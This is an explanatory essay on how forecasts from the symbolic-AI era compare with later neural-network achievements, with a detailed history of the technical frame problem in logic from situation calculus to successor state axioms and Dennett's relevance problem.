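# Past predictions about AI progress, including the frame problem, compared with later achievements

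## What symbolic AI was and how its forecasts can be checked

From the 1950s to the 1980s, most researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) tried to build thinking machines from explicit statements and hand-written rules, an approach now called symbolic AI. They publicly predicted what their programs would soon do, often giving a date, while critics predicted what such programs would never do. Most of those dates have passed, and machines now do many of the things the two sides argued about. But they do them largely by methods that the symbolic researchers were not relying on, so it takes some care to judge who was right about what.

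A small example shows how the approach works. Suppose a programmer gives a household robot two facts and one rule:

- On(cup, tray): the cup is on the tray.
- In(tray, kitchen): the tray is in the kitchen.
- If On(x, y) and In(y, z), then In(x, z): whatever is on a thing is in the same room as that thing.

The program looks for values that make both conditions of the rule true, finds x = cup, y = tray and z = kitchen, and adds a new fact, In(cup, kitchen), which nobody typed in. Anyone can check the step by hand. But the program contains nothing about cups beyond these lines, so it can't determine whether the cup would break on the floor until somebody writes a rule about dropping things. And if the robot carries the tray into the hall, the program needs a way to determine which of the old facts still hold, a difficulty named the "frame problem" in 1969.

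Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, made the boldest claim for symbolic AI in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds structures made of symbols and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. A structure designates an object if the machine can use the structure to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. They proposed that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" meant that anything with general intelligence would turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system, and "sufficient" meant that people could organise any large enough symbol system to be intelligent. They presented this as an empirical hypothesis that could be false, so it is also a prediction.

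A neural network works differently. It consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Nobody writes rules for the task. Training repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures its error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Such a model can produce the answer that the cup is in the kitchen, but no line in it states the rule about trays. Whatever produces the answer in place of that rule is spread across a huge number of weights. Neural networks run on ordinary computers, but this alone does not vindicate Newell and Simon, who explicitly claimed more than that a computer could carry out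 the computation.

### The Dartmouth proposal

The field took its name from a grant application. In August 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, joined Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories in asking the Rockefeller Foundation to help pay for a "2 month, 10 man study" the following summer, at an estimated cost of $13,500. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), they conjectured that one can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" in one or more of these problems that summer, provided that a carefully selected group worked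 on it together. They thought the main obstacle was that nobody yet knew how to write programs that took full advantage of existing computers.

This forecast is more modest than its reputation suggests. The four men had not promised a thinking machine by September, though Hertog writes in Dartmouth's alumni magazine that the meeting came nowhere near building the one McCarthy had envisioned. They were more cautious still in their individual research plans. Rochester wanted a machine to show originality, either by copying what the brain does or by running a program written for a class of problems that require originality. He wrote that either approach would probably work eventually, but he could not say "how many years or generations it would take". Minsky hoped to have a model nearly ready for programming by the time the summer began. The plan was not purely symbolic, since "neuron nets"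 were one of its seven topics and Minsky had already built a machine to simulate learning by nerve cells.

Three decades later McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, set down what he remembered of the result. The foundation gave $7,500, too late for most people's summer plans. Some invitees never came, and almost all the others came for short and only partly overlapping stays. There was "no real joint work" and no report. The only participants with results from running programs were Newell and Simon's team, with a program that proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel of IBM, with one that learned checkers. McCarthy did trace two later achievements to the meeting, a program of 1959 that proved theorems in geometry and the programming language Lisp, which he began in 1958. (He also remembered asking for $15,000, a small reason to grade forecasts from the original document and not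 from what the forecaster recalls of it.)

### Four parts of a forecast

Did the Dartmouth forecast fail? The question is easier to answer in pieces. A forecast about AI can contain up to four claims, and each can be right or wrong on its own:

- the task that a machine will perform,
- the date by which it will do so,
- the method that will get it there,
- what success would show, for instance that the machine understands something or that general intelligence is close.

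An invented example shows how a forecast can be right in some ways and wrong in others. In 1960 an engineer predicts that by 1975 a machine will identify birds from sound recordings as reliably as a good field naturalist. He expects it to use rules about pitch and rhythm that ornithologists write for each species, and he says that such a machine will understand what birdsong is for. No machine matches the naturalists until 2018, and the one that does is a neural network trained on several hundred thousand labelled recordings. The engineer was right that a machine could do the task, but he was wrong about the method and missed the date by 43 years. Hardly anyone who uses the machine thinks it understands what birdsong is for, since it only names the sounds. An admirer could call the engineer a visionary and a critic could call his forecast a failure, and both would have their facts right.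 The size of the error in the date also depends on the test. If the test had covered only twenty common garden birds, a machine might have passed it in 2008, and the forecast would have been off by 33 years instead of 43.

A forecast can be right about what AI will do but wrong about the method. In a study of AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) argued that capabilities are probably easier to forecast over long periods than the technical solutions behind them, because economic and other incentives favour particular capabilities more strongly than particular solutions. For example, people who want a machine to identify a bird do not much care how it does so.

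Even so, forecasts of method have occasionally been right. Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) reprints remarks that Shannon made to a panel in 1961. He suggested that recognising patterns or translating languages efficiently might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components perform a function together and no single component has an easily described job. That is a fair description of a neural network, although today's networks are programs on digital chips, not the new kind of machine he had in mind. He was also broadly right in 1963, when he said he expected nothing very spectacular from simulated nerve nets within a decade or two unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology.

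The Dartmouth forecast is hard to grade on the same scheme. It had a clear date, the end of summer 1956, but its task was a "significant advance". McCarthy's list of results shows at most the beginnings of one, and a strict grader would find none. The forecast also called for a selected group to work together, which did not happen. The conjecture behind it was about what is possible in principle, so a bad summer could hardly refute it. It is also unclear whether later success supports the conjecture. Language models use language, but nobody first described precisely how people do it. The weights of a trained network could be called a precise description, but nobody wrote it or can read it, and McCarthy and his colleagues probably meant one that people could read.

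### A classification, and a verdict on Dartmouth

The best-known attempt to sort such claims systematically is by three researchers who treated as a prediction any statement about future AI that events could prove false. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, distinguished four types:

- Timelines and outcome predictions put a date on a milestone. One from 2011 had AIs replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade.
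- Scenarios state what follows if certain conditions hold: if human-level AI is easy to copy and cheap to run, mass unemployment results.
- Plans state that a particular course of action will reach a goal, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan.
- Issues and metastatements name problems that some or all approaches face, up to outright claims of impossibility.

Much of what critics of symbolic AI wrote is of the last type. It usually has no date and sometimes makes no testable claim. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, for instance, argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem (any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved) that AI is impossible, but his argument sets no limit on a machine's observable behavior. Armstrong and colleagues extract from such arguments a weaker claim that events could contradict. In Lucas's case,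 the claim is that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs. The critic may disown the weaker claim, and a hostile reader can easily extract a silly one, so Armstrong and colleagues ask for the most reasonable testable version.

They also sort predictions by what supports them: causal models, extrapolation of trends, comparison with similar past cases (the "outside view"), philosophical argument, and the judgement of experts or non-experts. They class the Dartmouth proposal as a plan based on expert judgement and the outside view, and judge that it was very wrong but had looked very good at the time. The proposers had built computers and programming languages, so they had direct feedback on what machines could do. They had broken the problem into parts, and they knew that trying every possible answer in order was hopeless. Throughout their careers they had made simple models of complicated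 problems and then improved the models, and AI looked like another problem they could treat this way. Computers already did mathematics that only very able people could do, and nobody had yet noticed how often tasks that people find easy, such as following a sentence, are hard for a machine.

The authors think a sceptic in 1955 would still have had reasons for doubt. Philosophers had long been pointing out how complex the mind is. The IBM 701, which Rochester had helped to design, had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes, so anyone who thought such a machine could be intelligent was assuming that most of what the brain does is waste. The authors single out a subtler error. The proposers understood certain concepts informally, could capture part of that understanding in a formal model, and concluded that they could capture all of it.

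That diagnosis is convincing, but the grade is harsher than the proposal deserves. Armstrong and colleagues mark it down because every task in it proved far harder than McCarthy's group expected and remained unfinished "even today". They were writing in 2014, before large language models, and McCarthy's group had offered an advance on one or more of the tasks, not the completion of all of them. They also wish the proposal had admitted that some parts might turn out to be hard, which is close to what Rochester did on his own page. A reader commenting on *AI prediction case study 1*, the forum version of the analysis, offers a better comparison. The commenter writes that the proposal, with its stated scope, staff and schedule, resembles the estimate for an ambitious engineering project, and that people who write such estimates tend to fit them to the deadline and the budget.

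### Why many old forecasts cannot be graded

The Dartmouth text survives in full and includes a date, but most old forecasts offer less to check. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts of ten years or more and found that he could learn little from it.

The most common problem in checking forecasts is vague wording. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines" is harder. It is unclear how many services count as "many", or whether a machine would qualify if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it played superb chess. Another 1964 forecast was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true could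 vary widely depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A vague forecast can sometimes still be judged because every sensible reading gives the same verdict, but often the verdicts differ.

Few early forecasters gave probabilities, which also makes their records hard to judge. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is a good record for someone who gave each a 50% chance but a poor one for someone who claimed to be 90% sure. Cautious forecasts could be hard to check too. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected people and computers to work in partnership for a period before machines could do much thinking alone. He estimated that this period would last 15 years but added that it might be 10 or 500, a range so wide that almost nothing that happens before the 2460s could prove him wrong. A grader also needs to know how hard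 a forecast was, but Muehlhauser could rarely find a baseline to compare it with, such as a simple extrapolation or a poll from the same year.

Even a clear forecast needs an agreed test and someone who intends to apply it. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the organisers nor the funders of the most prominent long-range forecasting studies ever checked the results. Brundage, a researcher, did grade his own AI forecasts for 2017, only about a year after making them. He had trouble deciding what counted as "impressive" progress and found that he had left out some details of how to score programs on Atari games. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that a forecast date is meaningful only if the target can be measured and the observations along the way are comparable.

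The last obstacle is that the forecasts people remember may not be typical. Muehlhauser traced many of the famous ones to their sources and concluded that AI hype did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that some of the best-known quotations, including Simon's about machines doing any work a man can do, sound more extreme out of context. Most early papers contained no opinion on the speed of progress, and researchers who expected it to be slow may have had less reason to write about it than the optimists. Systematic collections can be skewed too. Armstrong and colleagues used a database of 257 AI predictions, 95 of them with timelines, which two searchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had compiled. When Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from a collection begun at the same institute, about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists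 from the 1990s, and the people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the older record as informal, with fuzzy targets and no systematic tracking.

Sometimes a qualification disappears for innocent reasons. When *AI Magazine* reprinted the proposal by McCarthy and colleagues in 2006, the editors left out the four individual research plans to save space. The reprint therefore includes the sentence about a significant advance in one summer but omits Rochester's "years or generations".

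## The frame problem in logic and how it was solved

McCarthy's plan for a thinking machine relied on mathematical logic. A program would store its knowledge of the world as formulas and act when it could prove from them that a course of action would reach its goal. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, developed a notation for such proofs, the situation calculus. They found that even simple proofs failed unless they also wrote down what each action leaves unchanged, and they named this difficulty the frame problem. The problem is how to describe what an action changes without listing everything it doesn't change. Philosophers later gave the same name to a wider question about relevance, so the version in logic is now often called "the technical frame problem."

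In the situation calculus, a situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can write that down, so a program has only some facts about each situation. A fluent is a property of the world that can change over time, such as the position of a block or whether it is raining in a given place. The expression result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that comes about when person p performs action a in situation s. One rule is that if p is at a safe in situation s and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results when p uses the key.

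McCarthy and Hayes encountered the frame problem when they tried to prove that a person could start a telephone conversation by looking up someone's number in the phone book and dialling it. They assumed that the caller has a phone book and a telephone, that the other person is listed and at home, that looking up a number gives the caller that number, and that dialling the number of someone who is at home starts a conversation. The conclusion did not follow, because these premises did not guarantee that the caller would still have the telephone after opening the phone book, or that the other person would still be at home. They repaired the proof by adding both facts to the rule about looking up numbers, and admitted that the repair was "quite ad hoc".

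### Painting and moving

A simpler example has since become standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives two effect rules, one for painting an object x and one for moving it:

- After Paint(x, c), Colour(x, c) is true.
- After Move(x, p), Position(x, p) is true.

Suppose object A is red and in the house. A robot paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The rule for moving implies that A is now in the garden, but the rules do not imply that A is still blue, though anyone would expect it to be. The rule for painting gives A's colour after the painting, and no rule connects its colour before the move with its colour after it. A conclusion follows in logic only if it is true in every world compatible with the premises, and these rules are compatible with a world in which moving an object turns it green.

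The obvious repair is to add frame axioms, formulas stating that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged:

- If Colour(x, c) is true before Move(x, p), it is still true afterwards.
- If Position(x, p) is true before Paint(x, c), it is still true afterwards.

Now the first frame axiom carries the blue colour across the move, and the proof goes through. (The second would be needed if the robot moved the object first and painted it afterwards.)

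Two extra formulas are manageable, but the number grows quickly. With M actions and N fluents there are M×N pairs, and every pair needs a frame axiom unless the action changes the fluent. With 10 actions and 20 fluents there are 200 pairs. If each action changes just one fluent, the programmer writes 10 effect rules and 190 frame axioms. With 1,000 actions and 5,000 fluents, the programmer needs almost five million frame axioms. Each new fluent requires up to 1,000 more, and it is easy to forget one.

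In the abstract of *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), McCarthy accepted that people could write out the axioms for a few actions and properties, but he called this "unreasonable and even infeasible" for a general database of common-sense knowledge. He thought there must be a better way, since people are not conscious of all the facts these axioms state and don't mention them when they explain what an action does. In a lecture at an AI conference, McCarthy (1985) gave the example of an axiom stating that turning over one of his index cards did not affect his being in Los Angeles.

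### Frames and the STRIPS convention

McCarthy and Hayes saw two possible solutions in 1969 and mentioned a third that they had hardly investigated. The first was to declare that certain fluents belong to a "frame" and describe an action by listing only the fluents in the frame that it changes. Assignment works this way in a programming language, where setting x to 5 does not change y. The name comes from the coordinate frames of geometry, in which a point can change one coordinate and keep the others. McCarthy later thought that "persistence problem" might have been a better name.

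Frames remove the frame axioms but create problems of their own. To prove that a move leaves the colour alone, the program must prove that position and colour are different fluents. For 20 fluents there are 190 such pairs, so a programmer who writes a separate axiom for each pair can end up with as many formulas as before. McCarthy's draft of *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) leaves it as an exercise to prove the fluents distinct using a number of axioms proportional to the number of fluents, for example by numbering them. His more serious objection was that whoever adds a new fluent has to know which frame to put it in. He wanted people to be able to give a program new facts one at a time, as they give them to each other.

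Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of SRI, a research institute in California, took a more practical approach in their planning program, STRIPS (1971). In STRIPS, each action has a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add, and everything else in the database stays the same. Painting A blue deletes Colour(A, Red) and adds Colour(A, Blue). The description of this action does not mention position, so position does not change. Ten actions need ten descriptions and no frame axioms.

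McCarthy's notes *The Frame Problem in the 1980s* (1980) call the STRIPS solution "rather naive." For example, if block C is on block B and B is on block A, the database may also contain the derived fact that C is above A. When the robot moves C to the table, STRIPS replaces the fact that C is on B with the fact that C is on the table, but it leaves the now false fact that C is above A. This can be fixed by treating "on" as primary and deriving "above" from it when needed. But in everyday life it is often unclear which facts are primary. If Pat went from Palo Alto to Boston, Pat's car and clothes may or may not have gone too, depending on whether Pat was moving house or taking a trip.

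Such indirect effects are called ramifications, and they were a problem for every later solution too. The STRIPS database also described only one situation at a time, so a program could not compare two situations or reason about both at once. This limit mattered more to logicians than to engineers. In a 1987 draft, McCarthy accepted that STRIPS solved the frame problem, subject to this limit.

### Why ordinary logic cannot state the law of inertia

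McCarthy wanted a single rule to replace all the frame axioms. The rule, which researchers call the law of inertia, is easy to state in English: a fluent keeps its value unless something is known to change it. But it is only a default, since it can be wrong in any particular case, and classical logic cannot express defaults.

The obstacle is a property of classical logic called monotonicity. A conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added, because the old proof is still valid. Suppose a program concludes by the law of inertia that a red block stays red when the robot moves it. The program then receives the fact that the robot moved the block into a pot of blue paint. A person would drop the old conclusion, but in classical logic it still follows, so the program now has a contradiction. The programmer could have written an exception for paint pots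 into the rule, but nobody can list all such exceptions in advance.

People constantly withdraw conclusions when they learn new facts. McCarthy gives an example in *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1990). If you learn that someone owns a car, you conclude that you could ask him for a ride, but you drop that conclusion if you then learn that the car is in the garage for repairs. In the late 1970s and in 1980, several researchers proposed logics that allow this, which they called non-monotonic. McCarthy and Raymond Reiter each proposed one, and Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle developed a third together.

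Reiter's version adds default rules to the ordinary axioms. His rule for the frame problem says roughly that one may conclude a fluent still holds after an action if it held before the action and assuming it still holds is consistent with everything else. Reiter did not test the rule on any particular set of actions. According to *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* (Lifschitz, 2015), one could say in 1980 only that the rule looked promising.

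McCarthy's version, circumscription, uses a predicate Ab, for "abnormal". The law of inertia becomes an ordinary formula: if a fluent held before the action and the case is not abnormal, then the fluent holds afterwards. This formula alone can't prove that any fluent persists, since every case might be abnormal. A conclusion therefore only has to be true in all the minimal models, which are the ways the world could be in which no abnormality can be removed without violating some axiom.

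*Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem*, a September 1985 message signed "VAL" and probably written by Vladimir Lifschitz, works through a small example. Blocks 1 to 3 start on the table and blocks 4 to 6 on the floor, and then someone puts block 4 on the table. The example replaces the frame axioms with one formula, under which any block that isn't abnormal stays where it is, and an instruction to minimise abnormality. Block 4 must be abnormal because its position has changed. Nothing forces any other block to be abnormal, so in the minimal model the other five stay where they were.

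In his 1985 lecture, McCarthy showed a version of this for moving and painting blocks and said that the frame problem was "substantially solved". He added that he would not be surprised if it recurred.

### The Yale shooting problem

The problem recurred almost at once. According to the same 1985 message, the method "doesn't quite work" when several situations follow one another, because making things as normal as possible in one situation can conflict with doing so in another. Steve Hanks and McDermott, both at Yale, published a very simple example of the conflict in 1987.

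A man called Fred is alive and a gun is empty. Someone loads the gun, waits a while and then shoots at Fred. Loading makes the gun loaded, shooting a loaded gun at Fred kills him, and shooting also empties the gun. No rule gives waiting any effect. Everything else is left to the law of inertia, so Fred should die. But there are two minimal models:

| | At the start | After loading | After waiting | After shooting |
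|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome: gun | empty | loaded | loaded | empty |
| Expected outcome: Fred | alive | alive | alive | dead |
| Unintended outcome: gun | empty | loaded | empty | empty |
| Unintended outcome: Fred | alive | alive | alive | alive |

The expected outcome has three abnormalities: the gun changes when someone loads it, and both the gun and Fred change at the shot. The unintended outcome has two, because the gun changes at the loading and again, for no reason, during the wait, and the shot then does nothing. Removing the unexplained change during the wait leaves the gun loaded at the shot, so Fred dies and new abnormalities replace the old one. Neither set of abnormalities therefore contains the other, and both models count as minimal. Choosing the outcome with the fewest abnormalities would be even worse, since it would favour the one in which Fred survives.

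A person rejects the second outcome because nothing caused the gun to become empty. McCarthy's form of circumscription compared only the abnormalities and did not take causes into account. The 1985 message suggests giving normality in earlier situations priority over normality in later ones. That would give the right answer for Fred, because the gun's unexplained change comes before his death.

Hanks and McDermott argued that the problem affected Reiter's defaults as well as circumscription. Lifschitz points out that they had translated McCarthy's abnormality predicate into a default and had not tested the rule Reiter himself proposed. Few people noticed this gap in the argument, and the example left many people doubting that default rules could solve the frame problem at all.

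### Reiter's successor state axioms

Several researchers found that for many purposes they did not need default reasoning. A programmer who has written down every action's effects usually also knows every way a fluent can change. If entering is the only action that puts someone in a room, then anyone who was outside and is now inside must have entered. Axioms of this kind, called explanation closure axioms, use only classical logic, and a program can generate them from the effect rules.

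In 1991 Reiter put the idea into a compact form, the successor state axiom. There is one for each fluent F:

F(do(a, s)) ⇔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here do(a, s) is the situation after action a in situation s, γ⁺ collects all the conditions under which a makes F true, and γ⁻ collects all those under which a makes it false. In words, F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. The second half does the work of the law of inertia. For the painting example the axiom comes out like this:

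- Colour(x, c) holds after action a if and only if a is Paint(x, c), or Colour(x, c) held before and a does not paint x a different colour.

Moving an object does not paint it, so a blue object stays blue when the robot moves it. Fred's case needs two axioms. The gun is loaded after an action if and only if either the action was loading it, or it was loaded before and the action was not shooting. Fred is alive after an action if and only if he was alive before and the action was not shooting with a loaded gun. Waiting is neither loading nor shooting, so the gun stays loaded, and the only possible outcome is that Fred dies.

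With 10 actions and 20 fluents, 20 successor state axioms replace the 10 effect rules and 190 frame axioms. The program also needs a compact way of stating that the ten actions are all different, and 10 axioms stating when each action is possible, though it needed those 10 anyway. In the larger case, 5,000 axioms replace about five million. Each axiom gets longer as more actions affect its fluent, but the non-effects, which each needed a frame axiom before, do not add to its length.

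The title of Reiter's paper describes "a simple solution (sometimes)", and the qualification is justified. The "if and only if" assumes that the list of causes is complete. If it later turns out that dipping a block in a paint pot also changes its colour, someone must rewrite the axiom for colour, whereas McCarthy had wanted people to be able to add new facts without changing the old ones. The method is also hard to extend to ramifications.

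### The return of Reiter's default

Reiter's default rule of 1980 also turned out to work, for a reason found in another part of computer science. In Prolog, a programming language based on logic, a program can treat a statement as false when every attempt to prove it fails. In 1987 two researchers noticed that Prolog rules using this device correspond closely to Reiter's defaults. So software that could run many default rules already existed when Reiter published his theory, but nobody had thought of using it that way.

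In Lifschitz's example, Alice is in a room and Bob is outside, and then Bob enters. A Prolog program of six short lines, two of them versions of the frame default, correctly lists both Alice and Bob as being in the room afterwards. Writing the program requires stating the effects of actions differently than in classical logic. The Prolog rule "if Bob enters, he is in the room" can only be used to infer that Bob is in the room from the fact that he entered, whereas in classical logic the same statement also implies that if he isn't in the room, he didn't enter.

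The same change rules out the unintended outcome in which Fred survives. That outcome depends on reasoning backwards from the assumption that Fred stays alive to the conclusion that the gun was not loaded at the shot, and so must have become empty during the wait. If the rule about shooting can be applied only forwards, no rule can establish that the gun became empty, so it stays loaded by default and Fred dies.

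Faster programs called answer set solvers followed. One serious application was the RCS Advisor, which checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in space if several parts of its control system failed. One of its rules applied the frame default to wires, so that a signal on a wire keeps its value from one moment to the next unless there is reason to conclude otherwise. The designers had good reason to prefer this to explanation closure, because almost every change in such a system is a ramification. Flipping a switch directly changes only the switch's position, and the other changes follow from rules describing how the system's parts are connected. With the frame default, the designers could state the direct effect and the connections separately and let the program work out the other changes.

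### Everything that can go wrong

McCarthy and Hayes had also described the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs in order to work. This is now called the qualification problem, and it is separate from the frame problem, which is about what an action leaves unchanged. Their example was a rule that if you dial the number of someone who is at home, you will be in conversation with them. The rule can fail because the page has been torn out of the phone book, the entry is wrong, the phone system is out of order, or the other person suddenly falls ill. A programmer can write an exception for each of these, but it is always possible to think of another.

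McCarthy hoped that the same kind of logic would handle both the frame problem and the qualification problem. His later example was crossing a river in a boat. One can list a leak or missing oars in advance, but nobody would think to list a fence down the middle of the river. With circumscription, the program assumes that there are no obstacles beyond the ones it can infer, so it concludes that the boat can cross. It withdraws that conclusion if someone mentions the fence. McCarthy was unsure how the two problems were related. His 1980 notes record the suggestion that the frame problem may be only a part of the qualification problem, "the left ear of the elephant". Hayes thought that the frame problem was separate and easier.

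A program can sensibly ignore, by default, obstacles it has no information about, but this default does not help it detect an actual obstacle, such as a fence. The solutions to the technical frame problem do not solve this problem.

### McDermott's doubts and the later verdict

McDermott's change of mind carried some weight because he had helped to found non-monotonic logic. In *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy writes that McDermott "has become discouraged about the use of logic in AI", especially non-monotonic logic. The drafts and notes from early 1987 show McCarthy preparing a reply. McDermott had argued that the frame problem was mainly a problem for people who insisted on logic, that ordinary AI practitioners hardly knew about it, and that most steps in a logical proof about actions would be spent showing that something was still true.

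He had a practical point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most symbolic programs used some form of what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, which changes the parts of the database that an action affects and leaves the rest as it is. STRIPS used more or less the same strategy successfully.

McCarthy had a good reply about the length of proofs. Suppose a robot has performed 1,000 actions and needs to know whether a certain block is still the same colour. If all the actions were moves, the program can use a general theorem that no sequence of moves affects anything but position, so the proof takes one step instead of one for each action. He admitted that this short cut would not work if it were completely random which actions affected which fluents, but then people could not easily work out the answer either. He also conceded much of McDermott's point about practitioners.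 Most of them in 1987 did not build systems that could learn about new fluents, and one can avoid the frame problem in several ways when the set of fluents is fixed. He and McDermott disagreed about whether the more ambitious goal was worth pursuing.

McCarthy's side won on the narrow question. The encyclopedia describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved" and refers to Murray Shanahan's book *Solving the Frame Problem* (1997) and to Lifschitz's article. Lifschitz makes the narrower claim that Reiter's frame default was "fully exonerated" by 2001, supported by efficient software and an important application. Shanahan and Lifschitz had both worked on the problem, so they were not neutral, but anyone can easily check their claim by running the examples. The encyclopedia adds that a full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, actions with uncertain results and continuous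 change, and that researchers are still making improvements.

McDermott may have been closer to right about the programme's importance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, most AI researchers would agree that logic is important in at least some central areas, but only "an influential minority" thinks it matters most.

### Hopes without dates

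McCarthy and Hayes did not predict when the frame problem would be solved or when general intelligence would be achieved, though their paper is partly a plan for achieving general intelligence. They expected the plan to be difficult to carry out. They called their notation "far from epistemological adequacy", meaning that it could not yet express what people know, and warned that their ideas about defaults were "very tentative and may prove useless". Those ideas turned out to be an early sketch of the approach that later worked.

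They did make one forecast about method. Trying to understand intelligence first suited them better and seemed "likely to succeed sooner" than simulating natural selection by letting programs evolve in a demanding environment. They thought simulated evolution might produce artificial intelligence without anyone understanding it, but that this would be dangerous, because a program "might get out of control" if its designer could not tell how its intelligence worked.

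That forecast looks wrong now. Training a neural network does not simulate natural selection, but it has the feature that worried them, since it produces capable programs whose workings their designers do not fully understand. By 2026, the systems with the widest range of abilities came from training rather than from hand-written facts. The forecast is hard to settle completely because it gave no date, and a defender could still say that the logical approach will succeed later.

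In 1985, McCarthy was too early in calling the frame problem substantially solved, at least by the method he was showing, but he was right to expect it to come back. *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* also predicted, without giving a date, that the need for specialised kinds of inference would be temporary, because researchers would learn to control general logical reasoning better. In Lifschitz's account of the frame default, however, progress came largely from researchers restricting themselves to simple kinds of rules and writing specialised software that could process them quickly.

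### What people still have to write

All these solutions require a person to first choose the fluents, name the actions, and write down when each action is possible and what its effects are. The law of inertia then determines what does not change, but it cannot supply an effect that the programmer forgot.

Making inertia the default even makes forgetting more harmful in one respect. Leaving out a frame axiom kept the program from reaching a conclusion it should have reached, but with inertia as the default, leaving out an effect leads the program to a false conclusion. If nobody has written that paint drips, the program concludes that the floor under the freshly painted block is still clean.

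This was manageable for the Space Shuttle, because engineers had designed the control system and knew what it contained, but it is harder for a kitchen. McCarthy's real aim was a store of general facts about the world that any program could use, and to which people could add facts without knowing what the program was for or how it worked. He wrote that this was "still a goal" and compared the existing ways of teaching programs to "education by brain surgery". Three decades later, Davis (2017), in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, still called common-sense reasoning a very difficult problem, although people had been trying to write this knowledge in logic since the earliest days of the field.

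Even a complete description would not explain how a program with millions of facts finds the few that matter for what it is doing. Daniel Dennett, Jerry Fodor and Hubert Dreyfus pressed this question. It does not arise in Reiter's formula, because whoever writes the axiom for a fluent has already decided which actions affect it.

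## The frame problem as a question of relevance

Philosophers asked how a machine could work out for itself which facts an action changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the discussion to Daniel Dennett, who asked in 1978 how a creature with many beliefs could keep them roughly true while its own actions changed the world. Jerry Fodor asked in 1983 how a robot's program determines which beliefs to check once the robot has begun to act. Their wider question, called the relevance problem, is how a reasoner finds what bears on its situation without examining everything it knows.

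The philosophers who raised this question were also making forecasts, though without dates. Dennett thought the problem was far from solved and might be insoluble as it was then formulated. Fodor argued that computation, as cognitive scientists understood it, could not explain how people reason in general. Hubert Dreyfus argued that symbolic AI could not escape the problem because the problem came from the field's mistaken picture of intelligence.

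### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) explains the problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has a spare battery on a wagon in a locked room, where a time bomb will soon go off. R1 finds an action that will bring the battery out, PULLOUT(Wagon, Room), and performs it in time. But the bomb is also on the wagon, so it comes out too. R1's memory contains the fact that the bomb is on the wagon, but the robot never works out what this implies for its plan. Dennett compares R1 to programs that follow the STRIPS convention, under which an action changes only what its description lists. The bomb's movement is a ramification, and later logics can handle it once somebody has written a rule that whatever is on a wagon moves with it.

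The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side-effects of a plan before acting. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just as it starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. Its deductions are correct, but any set of facts has infinitely many consequences, and R1D1 has no way of reaching the important ones first. Even checking only the stored facts could take too long. A robot that checked a thousand facts a second would need almost three hours to go through ten million.

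The last robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. The bomb goes off while R2D1 is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore. R2D1 has to derive each implication before labelling it, so the labels save no work. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky's explanation that axioms can only permit further conclusions, so adding axioms about relevance leaves all the unwanted theorems in place and produces more theorems about their irrelevance.

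The story misrepresents working programs, since no engineer would let a robot draw conclusions in an arbitrary order. An engineer could program R1D1 to check first where any explosives are, but the engineer would then have decided what is relevant, and that decision would suit only some cases. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Gryz, 2013) varies the story to show this. If the battery were on the floor, a robot picking it up could ignore the fact that the bomb was on the wagon. If it were −100°C outside, cold enough to freeze the bomb, the robot could safely pull out the wagon, so the temperature, which it had so far ignored, would matter.

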